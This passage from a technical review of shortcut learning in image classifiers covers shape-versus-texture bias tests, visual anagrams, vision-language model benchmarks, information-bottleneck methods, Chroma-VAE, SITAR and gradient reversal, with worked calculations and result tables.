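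Kim and colleagues also criticise the formula because it ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network whose answers match the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network with 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the cue-conflict pictures and allowed only the test's own classes, the answers matched the shape in 20% of cases and the texture in 30%, so the formula ignored half of them. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, the figures were 4% and 21%. These averages correspond to shape biases of 40% and 16%, from the same networks and the same pictures.

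As a replacement, they built 6,000 images that each present only one cue, and scored a network by how high it ranked the correct class among all its possible answers. By this measure, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to the two cues, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. People identify half the classes in the new set by shape (an hourglass, for example) and half by texture (brain coral, for example). The 0.49 therefore depends partly on which classes the researchers chose, but the drop from 0.77 suggests that much of the original figure was due to how the cue-conflict pictures were made.

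### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time instead of putting different kinds in conflict. They altered 800 photographs from 16 everyday classes and measured what share of its original accuracy a network kept. They disrupted shape by shuffling patches in a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid, weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps edges fairly sharp, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of any photograph.

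| Share of original accuracy kept | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP is a transformer that learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and captions.

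The 6-by-6 shuffle did a lot of harm to the performance of the ResNet-50 with basic training, while smoothing did little. This is strong evidence that the network does not recognise objects mainly by texture, since the shuffle preserves fur and grass inside the squares and smoothing degrades them.

The size of the gap is less informative because the two treatments differed in strength. On 800 ImageNet pictures, Burgert and colleagues found that nearly the same smoothing left about half of the fine variation, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. They acknowledge that their methods reduce a feature without eliminating it, and that some texture is still visible after smoothing. Texture also mattered more in a harder task. When a ResNet-50 had to choose between all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per class after smoothing,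 compared with 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Many of those classes are closely related breeds and species, which may be hard to tell apart without coat or skin patterns. Even so, losing local shape reduced accuracy more than losing texture did in 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

### What survives the objections

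The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, which can put an elephant's head in one corner and its feet in another, so it didn't need the overall arrangement for most of these photographs. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the finer grid, which cuts up the parts themselves. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies on local shape. Their result corrects the claim about texture but is still consistent with a dependence on fairly local parts.

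It is also compatible with the BagNet results. A 33-pixel window can contain a beak, so a BagNet's evidence can be small shapes as easily as textures. The large loss under the 6-by-6 shuffle does not imply that the network was using anything wider than such a window. Of the 192 by 192 positions a 33-pixel window can take on a 224-pixel picture, 44% lie entirely within one square after a 3-by-3 shuffle, but fewer than 3% do after a 6-by-6 shuffle. The finer shuffle would therefore put a seam through nearly every window a BagNet uses, even though a BagNet ignores how the windows are arranged.

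Shuffling the squares of an image creates artificial edges, which lower a network's score on their own. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of the shuffled squares onto the unshuffled picture. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone brought the basic ResNet-50 down to 54%, while actual shuffling brought it down to 7%. With a 4-by-4 grid, the figures were 81% and 55%. Displacing the squares therefore also matters, but part of every shuffling score reflects how well a network copes with artificial edges.

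This complicates the comparison between the two ResNet-50s. They share a design, and the version with modern training did far better on the 6-by-6 shuffle, so training clearly changes the result. But the modern recipe included blanking out rectangles and pasting pieces of one training picture into another. Burgert and colleagues note that a network trained this way has already practised something like the test. Modern training also wasn't always enough, since an EfficientNet kept 24% and a MobileNetV3 22%.

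For most classes, Burgert and colleagues picked the photographs that a pre-trained ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, which probably improved all the networks' results. A network may rely more on the arrangement of an object's parts when the parts themselves are ambiguous. They also caution that showing people an image briefly and having them choose from 16 classes doesn't capture everything human vision does.

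In some tests, networks that learn from language or learn to generate images also seem to depend less on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks given language guidance during training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models lean more towards shape than standard convolutional networks, with large differences between objects. Both results come from cue-conflict pictures, so they share the problems of that method. Kim and colleagues examined three OpenCLIP models and found a significant shape preference in only one with the original test, but in all three with their replacement.

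A high score after shuffling doesn't show that a network is unable to use the arrangement of an image's parts. CLIP kept 96% of its accuracy after the 3-by-3 shuffle, more than the basic ResNet-50, so it needed the arrangement even less. It might still represent the arrangement and use it when the parts are not enough. People kept 97% in the same test, and they can certainly see how parts are arranged. *SDCD* (2026) treats transformer image encoders, including CLIP's, as bags of patches that fail to perceive how the patches are arranged, and uses shuffling tests to examine this. But testing whether a network can use arrangement requires pictures that it can't label correctly without doing so.

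### The same pieces, a different animal

Doshi and colleagues made visual anagrams, sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At every step, the model produced a correction towards the wolf for one order of the tiles and towards the elephant for the other, and the researchers combined the two corrections. Because the two finished pictures contain exactly the same tiles, a classifier can't use the content of the tiles alone to tell which animal it is looking at.

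The dataset contains 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. For $N$ pairs, the Configural Shape Score is the share in which the classifier $f$ labels both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big].$$

$x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their correct labels, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores $1/81$, or 1.2%. A network that always responds only to the tiles gives both pictures the same label, so it scores zero.

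Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, and the best approached the human score.

| Network | How it learned | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | 16.7% |
| BagNets | Labelled pictures | 1.4–5.5% |

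SigLIP and the ViT trained on labels have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy, 75.0% and 76.4%, but they differ by 54 points here. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use arrangement. Both transformers have access to the whole image from the first layer, so that access isn't sufficient for a high score. The highest-scoring networks learned either from captions or without any labels, but their training data also differed from that of the other networks in amount and kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

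The BagNets are a check on the method, because a network could in principle identify the animal from the small shapes that form where two tiles meet, without relating distant parts. BagNets should be good at this, but the best of them, which gets 61% of ImageNet pictures right at the first guess, solved only four of the 72 pairs.

A network trained on photographs might also score low simply because it doesn't recognise painted animals, since the pictures resemble paintings in black on a grey background. Doshi and colleagues have separate evidence from the networks' internal representations. They compared how alike these were for pictures that shared tiles and for pictures that showed the same animal. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles were the most alike at every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP this was true only in the early layers. Past the midpoint, showing the same animal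 began to affect similarity, and by the final layer sharing tiles made no difference.

Another experiment found that DINOv2 combines distant parts of an image in its middle layers. When the researchers restricted attention in those layers so that each patch received information only from patches one or two steps away, the score fell sharply. Blocking the nearby patches instead hardly changed the score. The supervised transformer depended less on long-range attention.

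Across the 86 networks, the Configural Shape Score correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted photographs greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the Configural Shape Score. The same happened with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, and with a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer. A network can apparently lose its preference for texture without getting better at relating parts to each other. It may instead use other local features, such as a bird's beak rather than its feather pattern. A rise in shape bias after texture is suppressed therefore doesn't prove that the network now uses global structure.

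### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models answer in text, so they can attempt a much wider range of tests than a classifier with a fixed list of labels. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on pictures whose content appears only when the viewer combines many small elements. The 12 kinds of picture included animals drawn in typed symbols, and words or animals hidden in the layout of an unrelated scene. The models identified the content in 18.7% of cases on average, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, in 29.7%. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the same pictures. The models averaged 78.4% on ordinary photographs of animals.

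The overall average combines very different skills, such as reading fused Chinese characters and identifying the subjects of abstract portraits, so the scores on individual tasks are better evidence of whether classifiers rely on local detail.

| Picture | Models, range | People |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 54–88% | 71% |
| Animal drawn in typed symbols | 0–47% | 69% |
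| Animal hidden in a scene | 1–5% | 80% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 1–8% | 83% |

The models did well on the black and white pictures, which contain almost no texture, so they can recognise animals without it. Six scored higher on these pictures than on the ordinary photographs, but the two sets aren't equally difficult, because Pu and colleagues had discarded more than half of the black and white versions as illegible or badly distorted.

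The models failed when the small elements had a meaning of their own. In the hidden-animal pictures, the trees or buildings in a scene form an animal that can be seen only by looking at the picture as a whole. The models described the style of the scene correctly more than 90% of the time but almost never mentioned the animal. In the anagrams, the animal is the only recognizable picture, which may be why some image encoders do so well on them.

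The procedure could explain part of the gap between models and people, because the models had to describe the picture in their own words and got credit only if they named the target. Pu and colleagues checked this by giving three models the same 60 questions as two of the human participants. The models scored between 18% and 30%, while the people scored 67%.

Newer releases weren't consistently better. On animals drawn with typed symbols, GPT-4o scored 47%, GPT-5.1 45% and GPT-5.5 1%, although all three recognised about 79% of the ordinary animal photographs. Gemini-3.5-Flash did better than Gemini-2.5-Flash on text with missing strokes and on figures made of coloured dots, but worse on mirrored text.

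## Does compressing a representation remove shortcuts?

A network's internal representation of a photograph can hold far more information than the label requires, such as the lighting, the camera angle and the grass behind a cow. One proposed remedy for shortcuts is to limit how much information reaches the final classifier, in the hope that incidental details are discarded first. The original version limits only the total amount of information, while later methods target local features. Whether the original version removes a shortcut depends on how much information is needed to represent the shortcut and how much the shortcut reveals about the label.

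### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a label $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

The entropy of the label is 1 bit when half the photographs show tortoises and half show sea turtles, but it falls to 0.286 bits when 95% show tortoises, because guessing "tortoise" is then nearly always right.

The mutual information between a cue $Z$ and the label is the uncertainty that the cue removes:

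$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left once $Z$ is known. In the tortoise example, the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training photographs. If the two animals are equally common, the background cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.286, so it gives 0.714 bits about the label. Body shape, as the network reads it, agrees 90% of the time and gives 0.531 bits.

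The same measure applies to an image $X$ and its representation, or code, $Z$. $I(Z;X)$ is the amount of information the code carries about the image. If the code is a fixed function of the image, this amount equals the code's entropy, so a code that records only "land" or "water" carries 1 bit when the two are equally common. Adding noise to the code lowers the amount, because different images can then produce the same code.

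### The information bottleneck and its trainable version

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. It looks for the code that maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of each bit about the image, measured in bits about the label. At a price of zero, the code can copy the whole image. At a very high price, the best code is empty.

A neural network can't normally compute either term, since both require averages over all the images that might have produced a given code. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each term with a bound that a network can train on. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a bell curve over possible codes, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$ for each number in the code. During training, the network draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve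 and uses the code $z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon$. All the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, so training can still adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as usual.

To bound the label term, a second network, the decoder, assigns a probability $q(y \mid z)$ to each label. Its probabilities can't on average do better than the true ones, so

$$I(Z;Y) \ \ge\ H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid z)\big].$$

$H(Y)$ is fixed by the data. Raising this bound therefore amounts to lowering the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

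The price term depends on how the codes of all images are distributed, which nobody knows. Alemi and colleagues substituted a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$, a standard bell curve in every dimension, which gives

$$I(Z;X) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. For one dimension of the code with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ nats. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image has a KL divergence of zero and carries no information about the image. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL divergence of 2.32 nats, or about 3.3 bits.

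Putting the two bounds together gives the loss that the network minimises over $N$ training images:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[-\log q(y_n \mid z_n)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big).$$

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, this loss reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13% with $\beta = 0.001$. When $\beta$ exceeded about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The improvement is in accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show whether the loss removes shortcuts.

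Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, approximated the same objective with a different kind of noise. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training. Information Dropout instead multiplies each unit's output by a random factor, and the network learns how widely that factor should vary for each image:

$$z = \varepsilon \odot f(x), \qquad \log \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0, \alpha^2(x)\big),$$

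where $f(x)$ is the output without noise and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For ReLU units, the price of a non-zero output is $-\log \alpha(x)$ plus a constant. Halving the noise costs one more bit per unit, so the network has a reason to be precise only where precision helps it predict the label. Informative Dropout, or InfoDrop, is a different method, which targets texture.

### What compression provably removes

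The hope that compression produces robust networks rests partly on a theorem by Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They define a nuisance $n$ as anything that affects the image but is independent of the label. A code is sufficient if it keeps everything the image reveals about the label, so that $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$. For a sufficient code,

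$$I(z;n) \ \le\ I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

The proof starts from the fact that the code contains at least as much information about the image as about the nuisance and the label together, which gives $I(z;x) \ge I(z;n) + I(z;y \mid n)$. Since the nuisance is independent of the label, conditioning on it can't reduce the code's information about the label, so $I(z;y \mid n)$ is at least $I(x;y)$.

If a task has ten equally common classes and the image always determines the class, the label accounts for 3.3 bits. A 5-bit code that keeps all the information about the label can then hold at most 1.7 bits about any nuisance. The guarantee is weaker for codes of realistic size. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results with codes of roughly 10 to 100 bits, which leaves room for at least 6 or 7 bits about a nuisance.

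Experiments with Information Dropout agree with the theorem. Achille and Soatto pasted random handwritten digits over small photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They trained a second network to read the digit from the first one's representation. As they raised $\beta$, the second network got worse at reading the digit, while the first got better at classifying the photographs because it overfitted less. In another test, each picture contained one digit to classify and 21 distracting fragments. The network passed on information about the fragments at low $\beta$ but discarded it at higher $\beta$.

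The theorem requires a nuisance to be independent of the label, as the digits and fragments were, but a shortcut is related to the label in the training data. In the training photographs of tortoises and sea turtles, the background gives 0.714 bits of information about the label, so it isn't a nuisance and the bound doesn't cover it. The background would count as a nuisance in the new source, where it is independent of the label, but the classifier has already been trained by then.

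### What the objective keeps

In the star-and-moon pictures, position and shape both match the label in every training image. A code for position assigns 1 to every star and 0 to every moon, and so does a code for shape. The two codes are identical on the training data, so they have the same mutual information with the label and with the image. The objective therefore has the same value for both codes at every $\beta$.

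A result in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) leads to the same conclusion. If no training image appears with two different labels and the network is flexible enough, the best output under ordinary cross-entropy already contains all the information about the training labels and nothing else about the training images. Compressing that output further can only remove information about the label. Which cue the network uses then depends on something outside the objective, such as the cue's availability.

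When the cues are imperfect, the objective scores some codes better than others. The table compares four codes for the tortoise example: one that records both cues, two that record one cue each, and an empty code.

| Code | Bits about the label | Cost in bits | Value at $\beta = 0.1$ | Value at $\beta = 0.4$ | Value at $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and shape | 0.829 | 1.584 | **0.670** | 0.195 | −0.438 |
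| Background only | 0.714 | 1 | 0.614 | **0.314** | −0.086 |
| Shape only | 0.531 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.131 | −0.269 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Recording both cues takes less than 2 bits because they point to the same animal in 86% of photographs, so each partly predicts the other. Including shape as well as the background adds 0.115 bits of information about the label but takes another 0.584 bits to record, so it is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is below $0.115/0.584 \approx 0.20$. The background is worth keeping until $\beta$ reaches 0.71. Between these two values, the best of the four codes keeps the background and discards body shape, the core feature. Shape alone is never the best code, because it takes as many bits as the background and gives less information about the label.

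Removing the bottleneck doesn't solve the problem either. When the two cues disagree in training, the background indicates the correct class about twice as often as the shape does, so a classifier with access to both follows the background every time. Its clean and shifted accuracy are the same as those of a classifier given only the background. But its code still contains the shape information that the compressed code has lost, so a developer could retrain the final step on photographs from the new source.

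A code can also combine the two cues into three values: "tortoise", "sea turtle" and "the cues disagree". This code carries 0.816 bits about the label, uses 1.444 bits in total, and beats the other four codes when $\beta$ is between about 0.09 and 0.23. A classifier that uses it has to guess when the cues disagree, which lowers its clean accuracy to 92.5% but raises its shifted accuracy to 70%. A mild bottleneck might therefore help here, because it discards which cue pointed to which animal. Achille and Soatto point out that noisy codes can do better than any fixed code, so including them would change the exact thresholds again. Preferring shape would still not save any bits, because swapping the roles of the two cues in any code leaves the number of bits unchanged.

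### When an entropy limit does help

Compression can remove a shortcut if the core feature settles the label completely. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved this for linear classifiers trained on several environments, such as photographs from several places. Write $z_c$ for the core features and $z_s$ for the shortcut features. Their model of the data is

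$$y = \mathbb{1}[w^{*}\!\cdot z_c \ge 0] \oplus N, \qquad x = S(z_c, z_s), \qquad z_s = A z_c + W.$$

The label depends on which side of a boundary the core features fall on, apart from random flips $N$, which occur with the same probability $q < 1/2$ everywhere. The input $x$ is a reversible linear mixture of the core and shortcut features. In the training environments, the shortcut features follow the core features, with added bounded, zero-mean noise $W$.

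The theorem also needs the core features to be bounded and to leave a gap on either side of the boundary. In later environments, the core features must take values seen in training, but the shortcut features may take any values. Under these assumptions, ordinary training fails, and so does invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. Choosing the classifier with the lowest output entropy among those with an error of at most $q$ instead keeps the error at $q$ in every later environment.

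A small example from the paper shows why invariance isn't enough. The core feature and the shortcut are each 0 or 1 in training. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut usually does, more often in some environments than in others. A classifier adds the core feature to half the shortcut and outputs 1 if the total exceeds 0.75. It is correct for every combination of the two training values, so it is optimal in every training environment and passes the invariance test. But if the shortcut is 2 in a later environment, the classifier outputs 1 even when the core feature is 0.

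The entropy limit rules this classifier out. If the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time, a representation with both features has an entropy of 1.469 bits, while either feature alone has 1 bit. Of the two, only the core feature gives zero error. Similarly, in the general case, any weight on the shortcut features adds the noise $W$ to the classifier's score, which raises the score's entropy. Since the noise averages zero and the classifier is linear, removing it leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged.

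Ahuja and colleagues also found that ordinary gradient descent eventually stops using the shortcut in this example, but very slowly. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, a network with the penalty reduced the shortcut's weight to 0.001 times the core feature's weight. After the same time, the shortcut's weight in an ordinary network was still at least 0.09 times the core feature's.

The tortoise example breaks the assumption that the core features are fully informative, meaning that once they are known, nothing else in the image reveals more about the label. The background adds 0.298 bits to what body shape reveals, because it helps with photographs where the network misreads the shape. In the theorem, however, nothing in the image predicts the random flips. The background and shape codes both use 1 bit, but the background code has an error of 5% and the shape code 10%, so an entropy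 limit gives no reason to choose shape.

Ahuja and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the label depends on two core bits and some noise, but a single shortcut bit predicts it more accurately. The bottleneck then excludes the core features because they take more bits to encode. Requiring invariance across training environments can correct this if the shortcut's reliability varies between them. If the background in tortoise photographs is right 95% of the time in one region and 80% in another, no single mapping from background to probability would be best in both. A developer with only one source of photographs can't make that comparison.

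In their experiments, the researchers penalised the variance of the network's output, which is easier to compute than its entropy. The table shows accuracy on images from changed sources.

| Test | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Invariance penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, digit settles the label | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, colour adds information | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
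| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The first two rows follow the theory. The entropy penalty produces the whole gain when the digit determines the label, and the invariance penalty produces most of the gain when colour adds information. The entropy penalty's 50.2% in the second row is chance level for two classes, so the network may have stopped using colour without learning the digits. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the labels in Terra Incognita and COCO depend only on the object. The gains on those datasets fit this assumption, but networks can still misidentify the object.

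Kudo reports a milder benefit from label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct label slightly less than full probability, and shows that it acts as a bottleneck on the network's output. The test pictures combined a whole handwritten digit with 12 fragments cut from the same digit, so the fragments added no information. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network's answer included the fragments after ordinary training, but only the whole digit after label smoothing. Accuracy barely changed, from 97.99% to 98.05%.

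### Shortcuts take up little room

Networks that learn a shortcut often compress their input more than networks that don't. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, trained networks to separate odd from even digits after adding a small white patch to every even digit. They tracked an upper bound on $I(Z;X)$ during training. The bound rose and then fell sharply, and from about that point the network's loss on digits without the patch began to increase. When they varied the share of even digits with a patch from 50% to 100%, the bound settled at a lower level for higher shares.

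The same happened with portraits from CelebA in which every man had black hair and every woman had blonde hair. The calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, and the portrait experiment evaluated it on only 100 training images, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary networks. But they suggest a highly compressed representation can be a sign that a network has learned a shortcut.

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) deliberately narrowed the representation in networks that classified whether the person in a CelebA portrait had blond hair. They added a 10-by-10-pixel blue square to each blond portrait with 90% probability, then trained three networks, each with a hidden layer of 4, 32 or 128 units. Heatmaps showed that the 4-unit network focused most strongly on the square, while the larger ones also responded to other parts of the picture.

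They also trained a separate network to rebuild the portraits from a classifier's hidden layer. The hidden layer had kept the shortcut but lost most of the information about the person, so the network reproduced the square in sharp detail but the faces inaccurately. The faces in portraits with the square all came out looking much the same.

The heatmaps come from a single test portrait, and the number of units is only a rough measure of how many bits a layer can carry. Still, the result fits the tortoise calculation, since the square takes few bits to record and reveals a lot about the label. Both cues in this experiment are local, because hair colour is visible in a small patch, so the narrow layer favoured one local feature over another.

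### Collecting the shortcut in one part of the code

Chroma-VAE turns this tendency into a remedy. It uses a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which encodes an image as a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. Yang and colleagues split the list into two parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and trained the network in two stages:

1. A classifier predicts the label from $z_1$ alone, while the decoder rebuilds the image from both parts. The label therefore influences only what goes into $z_1$, which tends to take up the shortcut. Rebuilding the image requires the remaining detail, which goes into $z_2$.
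2. The developers freeze the encoder, discard the first classifier and train a new one on $z_2$.

In the experiment with the blue square, they then moved the square to the portraits of people who weren't blond. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 4.5%, and the classifier on $z_1$ scored 6.0%. The classifier on $z_2$ scored 87.2%, compared with 92.1% for a reference classifier meant to be free of the shortcut. With the square back on the blond portraits, the $z_2$ classifier scored 95.6% and the ordinary one 99.8%, so giving up the shortcut lowered accuracy by about four points.

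On Colored MNIST, where a classifier that read the digits perfectly would score 75%, the $z_2$ classifier scored 72.5% on images from the training source and 72.4% after the colours were reversed. An ordinary classifier scored 87.8% and 17.8%. Like the bottleneck, the VAE penalises the total information in its code, with a weight $\beta$ that Yang and colleagues normally set to 1. Tightening this limit by raising $\beta$ to 10 reduced accuracy on the colour-reversed images from 72.4% to 62.8%, and at 100 the classifier performed at chance.

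The other tests used less artificial shortcuts. In the first three rows of the table, the shortcut matched the label in every training image. The last row comes from chest X-rays in which the source of the scan predicted pneumonia 90% of the time.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Chroma-VAE: average | Chroma-VAE: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 64.2% | 29.4% | 82.0% | 54.4% |
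| Attractiveness, smile | 62.5% | 21.5% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Item of clothing, adjoining digit | 50.4% | 0.6% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
| Pneumonia, source of the scan | 85.0% | 10.3% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

On the X-rays, performance on the worst group improved, but average accuracy fell by 25 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the VAE, which didn't model the scans well enough to retain everything relevant to pneumonia.

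The split also has to be the right size, because if $z_1$ is too large, it captures the core feature as well and leaves $z_2$ with little to classify from. The method also assumes that the first classifier picks up the shortcut. If the core feature were more compact and predictive than the shortcut, the method would put it in $z_1$ and discard it. Some shortcuts are not compact, and Yang and colleagues name the land and water backgrounds of Waterbirds as a likely difficulty.

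### Adding noise only where it is needed

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, tested Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds and found a worst-group accuracy of 11.2%, below the 23.9% of an ordinary network. They also found that its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training codes, with logistic regression or a small network. They argue that $z_2$ still contains the shortcut at a reduced scale, which has little effect on the distances between codes but can be amplified by a trained classifier.

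Their own method, SITAR, leaves the shortcut in the code and makes the classifier less sensitive to it. It also starts from a VAE, with a price on the code that encourages each dimension to describe a separate property. For each dimension $j$, it computes the strength $v_j$ of the correlation between that dimension and the label, then adds noise in proportion:

$$\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha\, v_j\, e_j, \qquad e_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

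The classifier has to give the right label for the noisy code $\bar z$ and nearly the same output for $\bar z$ as for $z$. Pal and colleagues show that, for small noise, this adds a penalty of roughly

$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert^2$$

to the usual loss, along with a term for curvature. The derivative measures how strongly the classifier's output $f$ reacts to dimension $j$, so the penalty is heaviest for reactions to the dimensions that predict the label best.

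On Colored MNIST, with colour matching the label 90% of the time, SITAR scored 72.1% on the training source and 71.5% after the colours were reversed. When colour matched the label in every training image, an ordinary network's accuracy after the colour shift was 0% and SITAR's was 70.3%. When colour carried no information, SITAR's clean accuracy was 68.8%, against 74.4% for the ordinary network, so the protection lowers accuracy even when there is no shortcut.

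Results on photographs varied more. With no counterexamples in the training data, SITAR reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.9% for blond hair, 61.0% for attractiveness and 31.0% on Waterbirds. Starting from a pre-trained network, and with some counterexamples in training, it reached 87.3% on Waterbirds, barely above the 86.7% of Just Train Twice, a simpler method that retrains with extra weight on the images a first network got wrong. On tissue slides from hospitals absent from training, it scored 83.3% against 81.6% for ordinary training, a gap smaller than the variation between its runs.

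SITAR relies on the shortcut correlating much more strongly with the label than the core feature does. For a two-valued cue that agrees with a balanced label a fraction $p$ of the time, the correlation is $2p - 1$. In Colored MNIST, this gives 0.8 for colour and 0.5 for the digit, so if each cue had its own dimension, the penalty on colour would be about 2.6 times the penalty on the digit. In the tortoise example, the correlations are 0.9 for the background and 0.8 for shape, so the penalty on the background would be only about 1.3 times the penalty on shape. If the core feature had the stronger correlation, it would receive the heavier penalty.

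Pal and colleagues also tried the same noise at equal strength in every dimension. This didn't improve accuracy under distribution shift on Colored MNIST, while the targeted noise brought it close to the 75% ceiling. Like a plain bottleneck, equal noise limits how much information the network can use, but not which kind. A plain bottleneck therefore removes a shortcut only when the shortcut adds little to what the network can get from the core feature.

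## Can training penalise what single patches reveal?

A plain bottleneck penalises every bit equally, whether it records a patch of grass or the way a cow's legs join its body. To suppress local shortcuts specifically, a developer would have to penalise only what a small patch reveals about the label. One way to measure this is to train a second classifier on single patches only, and then train the main network to produce features that the second classifier can't use to predict the label.

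### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal lets two classifiers with opposing training objectives share one network. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in 2015 to make a network's features similar for images from two sources. The early part of the network, the encoder, feeds two branches. The main branch predicts the label, and a side classifier predicts whatever the developer wants to keep out of the encoder's features.

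*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes the layer between the encoder and the side classifier. This layer passes the encoder's output to the side classifier unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the side classifier's gradient by $-\lambda$. Training therefore improves the side classifier at its task while changing the encoder in the direction that makes the side classifier worse.

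The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the encoder is penalised for lowering the side classifier's loss. Suppose slightly strengthening a grass-detecting feature would lower the main loss by 0.5 and the side classifier's loss by 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the encoder's combined objective improves by 0.2, so the encoder strengthens the feature. With $\lambda = 2$, the objective worsens by 0.1, so the encoder weakens the feature.

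### A classifier at every location

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced Patch-wise Adversarial Regularization (PAR), which uses gradient reversal to make the label itself hard to predict from single patches. The paper opens with the example of the tortoise and the sea turtle.

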